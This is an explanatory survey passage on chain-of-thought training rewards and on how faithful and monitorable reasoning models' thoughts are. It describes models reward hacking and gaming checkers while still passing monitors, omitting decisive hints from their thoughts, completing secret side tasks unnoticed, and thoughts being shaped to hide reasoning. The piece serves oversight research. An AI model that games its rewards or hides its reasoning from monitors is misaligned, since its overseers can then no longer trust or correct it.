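Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them. Useful thoughts for these tasks therefore existed, but reward alone didn't lead the model to them. The examples also taught the model methods for solving the puzzles, so the gain doesn't come only from making thoughts matter more.

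The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, the measures rose and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding one measure generally also raised the other. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its thought, but the gains persisted when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring.

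A thought can earn these rewards and still be nonsense. In one puzzle, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. A model trained on causal importance filled two lists with invented numbers and concluded that the answer was 557, while one trained on sufficiency reasoned to an answer of −1.

With accuracy unchanged, causal importance may also have risen either because the thoughts became more useful or because the model became worse at answering without them. A model can raise its causal importance score by keeping its answer uncertain until the last line.

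In October 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues reported signs of this in *CRoS*. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, adding different rewards to the outcome reward, then tested it on new puzzles of both kinds and on five unfamiliar kinds.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar puzzles, % | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 37.0 |
| Outcome reward | 34.5 | 41.8 |
| With causal importance added | 32.5 | 34.2 |
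| With sufficiency added | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| With CRoS added | 34.5 | 46.8 |

Adding causal importance lowered scores only slightly on familiar puzzles, much as in the earlier experiments, but on unfamiliar ones the model scored lower than it had before training. The average thought shrank from 1,890 tokens to 316, and only 30% of thoughts explicitly derived the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the information that cutting removes. If a thought contains little useful information, the final answer is close to a guess, which easily changes wherever the program cuts the thought.

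Their own reward keeps every line of the thought and shuffles the order. If $\ell(z)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after thought $z$, and $\tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_M$ are shuffled versions, the score is

$$F=\ell(z)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde z_j)$$

Shuffling the lines should hurt a calculation whose steps build on one another more than a set of separate remarks. The program ranks the correct rollouts in each group by this score and gives wrong answers no credit for it. Thoughts stayed long, averaging 1,762 tokens.

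Shuffling can also miss facts that an answer depends on, because three independent facts can all be necessary and work equally well in any order. The score comes from a frozen copy of the untrained model, which may use the thought differently from the trained model.

### Which parts of a thought raise success

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, examined which parts of a thought matter. They measured the potential of a partial thought, which is the chance of success when the model continues from that point. VinePPO estimates the same chance for training, but the researchers used it only to study finished thoughts. They divided each thought into 20 parts and estimated the potential at each point from 128 continuations.

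The table covers thoughts that led to right answers on AIME 2024, excluding problems the model always solved. It shows the percentage of these thoughts with each of three patterns: an insight (one part raised the potential by more than 40 points), a tangent (the potential fell by at least 30 points), and a late spike (the potential was still below 5% just before the end).

| Model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike |
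|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 33 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 40 | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55 | 41 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 18 | 0 |

Many thoughts therefore contain a step that accounts for much of the progress toward the answer, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical. People wouldn't always pick the same step as the decisive one. When one Qwen2.5 model derived and solved a system of equations, its potential changed little, but the potential rose sharply when the model substituted the result into an equation it already had.

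Bachmann and colleagues attribute late spikes almost entirely to lucky guesses, which inflate pass@k. On one problem, Qwen3-0.6B generated a long thought, wrote that nothing in it supported an answer, and then guessed the right number, 80.

The table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also differ in many other ways. Selecting only thoughts that led to success also makes potential rise on average. In the two-thought example, the potential is 0.44 before the thought. Thought A lowers it to 0.2 and thought B raises it to 0.8. A accounts for 27% of the successes and B for 73%, so the average potential after the thought, among successes, rises to $0.27\times0.2+0.73\times0.8\approx0.64$.

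A step's potential and its causal importance can differ. When a model is allowed to continue, it can redo a calculation it always gets right, such as adding up the primes, so the potential stays flat. Bachmann and colleagues therefore warn that a stretch with flat potential may still contain necessary work.

Deleting a single step can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often recover the answer from other steps when an important one is missing.

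Giving one model's thought to another tests the thought's content more directly. Qwen3-0.6B solved noticeably more AIME 2025 problems when it continued from the first 20% of a thought by Qwen3-32B. It also benefited from thoughts by GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to a different model family. Some of the benefit may come from copying the answer, since a strong model can state an answer early and then use the rest of its thought to check it.

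### Hints that the thought leaves out

A thought can help produce an answer and still leave out what decided it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thoughts mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The thoughts that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

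Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The rate at which the model mentioned hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For example, if the question was what increases cancer risk and the hint pointed to fish, the model's thought might argue at length that fish is the right choice without mentioning the hint. The model had no incentive to mention it, because the reward was the same either way.

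The hint test measures something different from causal importance. A hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument that then leads to the answer. Cutting the argument short would change the answer, so the argument would be causally important even though it never mentioned the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Other tests judged many of the thoughts it flagged to be faithful, more than half in some models.

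The percentages also depend on the checking method, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from 12 open models. The share of thoughts classified as faithful was 74.4% with a search for set phrases, 82.6% with a search combined with a language model, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

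Anthropic notes that its questions may have been too easy to require a thought, and that a model solving harder problems might be unable to leave out its real reasons. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that thoughts may contain enough information for monitoring even if they omit some of it. METR suggests treating a thought as a scratchpad for work the model can't do in one pass, not as a story about how it decided.

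Outcome rewards don't always increase openness, even at first. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell during training in models that read images as well as text. In the CRoS experiments, outcome training lowered the share of thoughts that acknowledged a decisive hint from 20.2% to 18.8%, and adding causal importance lowered it to 10.7%. The shuffling reward raised it to 34.0%, but it also made the model more likely to follow hints and less likely to decline questions it should not answer.

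## When the hidden text itself is graded

A developer who trains a model to think can reward only the result or also score the thoughts themselves. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its thoughts in one language, and Liu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for criticizing its own drafts well. A developer might also want to discourage the model from rambling in its thoughts or using them to plan something the developer has forbidden.

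The main reason not to grade thoughts is that developers also use them to monitor the model. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the hidden thoughts for signs that the model is about to cheat or cause harm. Monitorability measures how well this works. Penalizing unwanted thoughts can remove them from the text without removing the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this with a small training run from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to hide thoughts from whatever computes the reward, but in 2026 both reported that they had failed to do so in part of their training.

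Scoring only the response, as Thought Preference Optimization does, also trains the thought, but two rollouts with equally good responses earn the same reward whatever their thoughts contain. A grader that sees the thoughts can give those rollouts different rewards. GRPO then magnifies even a small deduction for a remark in one thought, just as it magnifies small differences in R1's language reward when every answer in a group is right.

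### OpenAI's graders

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown graders the chain of thought (CoT) during some of the training of recent models. The graders were language models that scored rollouts, and their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the mistake when it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had read a draft of the disclosure, published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

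The affected models include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking and on under 3.8% for the most affected model.

OpenAI then looked for signs of damage. Graders that saw the thoughts agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. A monitorability score, based on evaluations from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

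In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on thoughts. The amounts it tried were not enough to change the properties it measured, such as how confident the thoughts sounded. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise raise about deploying these models. The tests rule out a large and obvious effect, but both the comparison of graders and the monitorability score could miss a small one.

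Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts. If the grader penalized only those, training could teach the model to stop mentioning it without changing the monitorability score. The grader would have penalized 0.1% of 1.5% of rollouts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI's staff may have read enough thoughts to know that nothing like this happened, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out. Redwood estimates the chance that the mistake suppressed such remarks at about 3%.

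The comparison of graders could miss a small effect. Two graders that never see thoughts might disagree on 3% of rollouts just because their prompts differ, which could hide another 1% where seeing the thoughts changed the score. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If thoughts changed the score in 1% of the 1.5% of rollouts with the affected grader, that would be 1.5 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, this is 150,000 rollouts, or about 290 training steps of the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Bhaskar and colleagues needed only 70 steps to get one rewarded word into 96% of a model's outputs. Their reward was far more consistent than anything the graders are likely to have applied, but even a tiny share of a huge run could be harmful.

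OpenAI's deliberate experiments address this problem, and Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they covered. But training may change how confident a thought sounds and whether it mentions a rare bad intention at different speeds. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like the latter. It also suggests publishing the average difference between scores given with and without access to the thoughts, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. That ratio would show directly how much of the reward came from the thoughts.

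Even in the bad case, a monitor would probably still notice a harmful action, because the model would have to think about the action while carrying it out. But OpenAI might have lost earlier evidence that the model had bad aims. Later models could also be affected, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of old ones. Redwood thinks this imitation and the spillover from training on visible responses are plausibly more important than the small share of thoughts that were graded.

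How convincing this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it has not shared. The scale of its reinforcement training, which matters most for judging a weak effect, is commercially sensitive. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

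### Anthropic's reward code

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar technical error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The error gave reward code access to the thoughts of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. It affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also affected.

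Anthropic's 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% don't show which company put more pressure on thoughts. A program that extracts a number from the final answer won't use a thought even if it receives one, but a model that judges the quality of the whole text may take the thought into account. In some of Anthropic's cases, the code included models of this second kind, called preference models. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thinks the error may have made the model somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets.

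When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's thoughts on mathematics problems with paraphrases, the model did just as well, so in mathematics it wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the exact wording. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed. Among attempts with long thoughts, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its thoughts. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise can't be attributed to the error alone.

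Anthropic's overall safety case depends little on thoughts being complete. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a full account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that if a thought doesn't legibly discuss some topic, the model is probably not doing long step-by-step reasoning about it. Reasoning left out of the text would have to happen inside single passes of the network, which limits how elaborate it can be.

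Criticism of Anthropic focused on its procedures. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to grading, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's thoughts had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. The article also praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI's disclosure later contradicted this.

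Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. An error affecting 8% of samples would be absent from 100 random ones only about once in 4,000 tries, while an error affecting 0.01% would be absent 99% of the time. An automatic test could find rarer cases by changing only the thought in a finished rollout and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that setting up a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

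One Redwood researcher also guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their thoughts than OpenAI's models do, and that these accidents are not the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the visible output, so training on the output may also shape its thoughts.

### Rewarding a thought for being informative

Keeping thoughts away from graders protects a model's existing monitorability but doesn't create any. Under an outcome reward, a thought needs to contain only what helps the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that early training with verifiable rewards can make thoughts more monitorable even when the reward doesn't target this, but the effect depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

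Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward for thoughts that doesn't judge what they say. It measures how much a thought reveals about the output that follows. Like the sufficiency reward, it needs no human labels. The underlying quantity is the mutual information between thought and output, given the prompt:

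$$I(a;z\mid p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid p,z)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid p)}\right]$$

This quantity measures how much more probable the output is given both the prompt and the thought than given the prompt alone, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the model's own rollouts. It is zero if the thought has no bearing on the output.

Computing $\pi_\theta(a\mid p)$ exactly would require a sum over every possible thought. But GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, so the program can average over their thoughts instead. For output $a_i$, written after thought $z_i$ in a group of $G$, the estimate is

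$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid p,z_i)-\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid p,z_k)\right)$$

The program scores each output after its own thought and after every other thought in the group. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16. They divided the estimate by the length of the output so that long outputs earned no extra reward, capped the result, and added it to the task reward.

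Suppose a model generates four alternative thoughts to add up the primes below 20. After two of them, 77 has a probability of 0.9 and 76 a probability of 0.1, and after the other two these probabilities are reversed. Each number has an average probability of 0.5. A rollout whose thought reaches 77 and whose answer is 77 gets $\log(0.9/0.5)\approx+0.59$ before any adjustment for length. A rollout whose thought reaches 76 and whose answer is 76 gets the same, although it is wrong. If the thought reaches 77 but the answer is 76, the rollout gets $\log(0.1/0.5)\approx-1.61$. The reward is therefore higher for outputs that match their thoughts, and only the task reward depends on correctness.

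If all four thoughts made 77 equally likely, every rollout that answered 77 would score 0, even if its thought set out the whole calculation. This is because a thought can reveal something about the output only if the output could have been different. The estimate also can't exceed the log of the group size, because the average includes the thought's own term. In a group of 16, the maximum is $\log 16\approx2.77$.

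### Why informative thoughts may still not help a monitor

A monitor usually wants to know one property of an output, such as whether a program solves the task or only passes the visible tests. Write $y$ for that property. Anwar and colleagues show that the information in a thought divides into two parts:

$$I(a;z\mid p)=I(y;z\mid p)+I(a;z\mid p,y)$$

The left term of the sum is information about the property, and the right term is information about everything else in the output. A thought that settles only a program's variable names may reveal a lot about the program's text but nothing about whether the program cheats. Some information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

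They also prove a limit on what reading the thought can add. If the best possible monitor's accuracy rises by $\delta$ when it sees the thought as well as the prompt, then

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(y;z\mid p)}$$

If thoughts carry 0.02 nats of information about cheating, for example, they can improve its detection by at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less, because it may misunderstand the thoughts or draw the wrong conclusion from them.

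A thought could also earn the full reward by repeating the answer in advance. Anyone who can read the output would learn nothing more from such a thought. Anwar and colleagues did not see this in their experiments and suggest two reasons: models tend to use thoughts to work through a problem, and the output is not yet settled while the model is writing the thought. The second reason is not very strong, since a model can write a complete draft in its thought and then copy it. Thought Preference Optimization's specific prompt called for drafts in the thought. It is not known whether copying stays rare under longer training.

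The experiments used tasks with a deliberate flaw. In one, Qwen 7B answered hard mathematics questions, and the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The reward also included the verdict of a monitor that read the thought. Trained on both rewards, the model learned to exploit the checker while still getting a favorable verdict from the monitor. Adding the mutual-information reward reduced the cheating. Across three such environments, thoughts also covered more of the reasoning behind the output and remained almost fully legible. The method matched a baseline that used the true labels to reward thoughts that led the monitor to the right verdict.

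### Repairing thoughts after training

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026), by the same researchers, turned the reward into a separate stage of training and made two main changes. The researchers capped the reward within each group, so thoughts above the cap gained nothing by becoming more informative. They did this because a high average can hide a few thoughts that reveal nothing. They also limited how far the probability of an output after a given thought could move from the original model's. Without this limit, the model could raise its score by giving phrases new meanings that no reader would understand. The mutual-information reward changed only the thought's tokens, and the limit acted only on the output's.

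The limit does not determine which thoughts the model writes. Monitorability can therefore improve because the model reveals what it was already going to do, or because it shifts to different thoughts and behaviour, and the reward does not favour either change.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B was first trained for 200 steps with a penalty for long thoughts. A judge model rated each thought from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained, and again for how easy it was to understand. The monitorability score combined the two ratings. The length penalty had lowered this score, and the new training stage then recovered part of the loss.

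| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered, % | Token savings kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6 | 72.5 |

The percentages correspond to a small recovery on the four-point scale, about 0.18 points on GPQA-Diamond, 0.04 on MMLU-Pro and 0.06 on AIME. The largest gain came on the material most familiar to the model, which had trained on questions from the GPQA collection.

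A harder test began with a Qwen2.5-7B model that earlier training against a monitor had damaged. The model often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its thoughts rarely showed this. The test then used a fixed monitor that read only the thoughts to look for the cheating programs.

| Model | Cheating programs flagged, % | Other programs wrongly flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
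| Damaged model | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Mutual-information reward, no limit on changed meanings | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Mutual-information reward with the limit | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The version with the limit made the monitor far more useful, though it still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating. It also produced the highest share of programs that passed the hidden tests, 48.6%. Longer thoughts explain little of the monitor's improvement, because a model rewarded only for length wrote thoughts nearly as long and the monitor flagged just 3.9% of its cheating programs. Using an ordinary average with the same limit, instead of concentrating on the least informative thoughts, let the monitor catch more of the cheating, 47.7%, but fewer of that model's programs passed the hidden tests.

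In their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report improvements in another damaged model, whose thoughts had become less useful after training on synthetic documents. They also tested undamaged models and found that monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and that the models' thoughts had more influence on their answers.

The training does not use a monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn from it which monitor to satisfy. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manage its thoughts selectively. On GPQA, after adjusting for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control the content of its thoughts.

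### The November 2026 study of two proxies

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, uses two proxies for monitorability. One is controllability, a model's ability to control its written thoughts. The other is how well a model reasons without writing any. A model that can do a task silently has less need to write out reasoning that a monitor can read, and a model that can control its written thoughts could in principle leave anything out of them.

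Both proxies can move in the wrong direction even when no one grades the model's thoughts. The study found that silent reasoning improves as pretraining makes the base model better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the effect of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models built on better text predictors can do more without a chain of thought, and called on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview gains slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of a thought, whereas Wei and colleagues found no such gain from rows of dots in 2022. Mythos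 Preview can still handle much longer mathematics tasks with a real thought than without one.

The finding about reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with earlier work. OpenAI's evaluations from December 2025 found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well models could control their thoughts and reported low scores, between 0.1% and 15.4%, which tended to fall with further post-training. The November study reports only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, so whether it raises or lowers controllability may depend on the model and the training tasks, as Xiong and colleagues found for monitorability.

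Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. Each measures what a model can do, but a model may still write out reasoning it could do silently, and it may never edit its thoughts even if it can. They still conclude that the two trends together mean models will become harder to monitor through their thoughts as developers build more intelligent systems.
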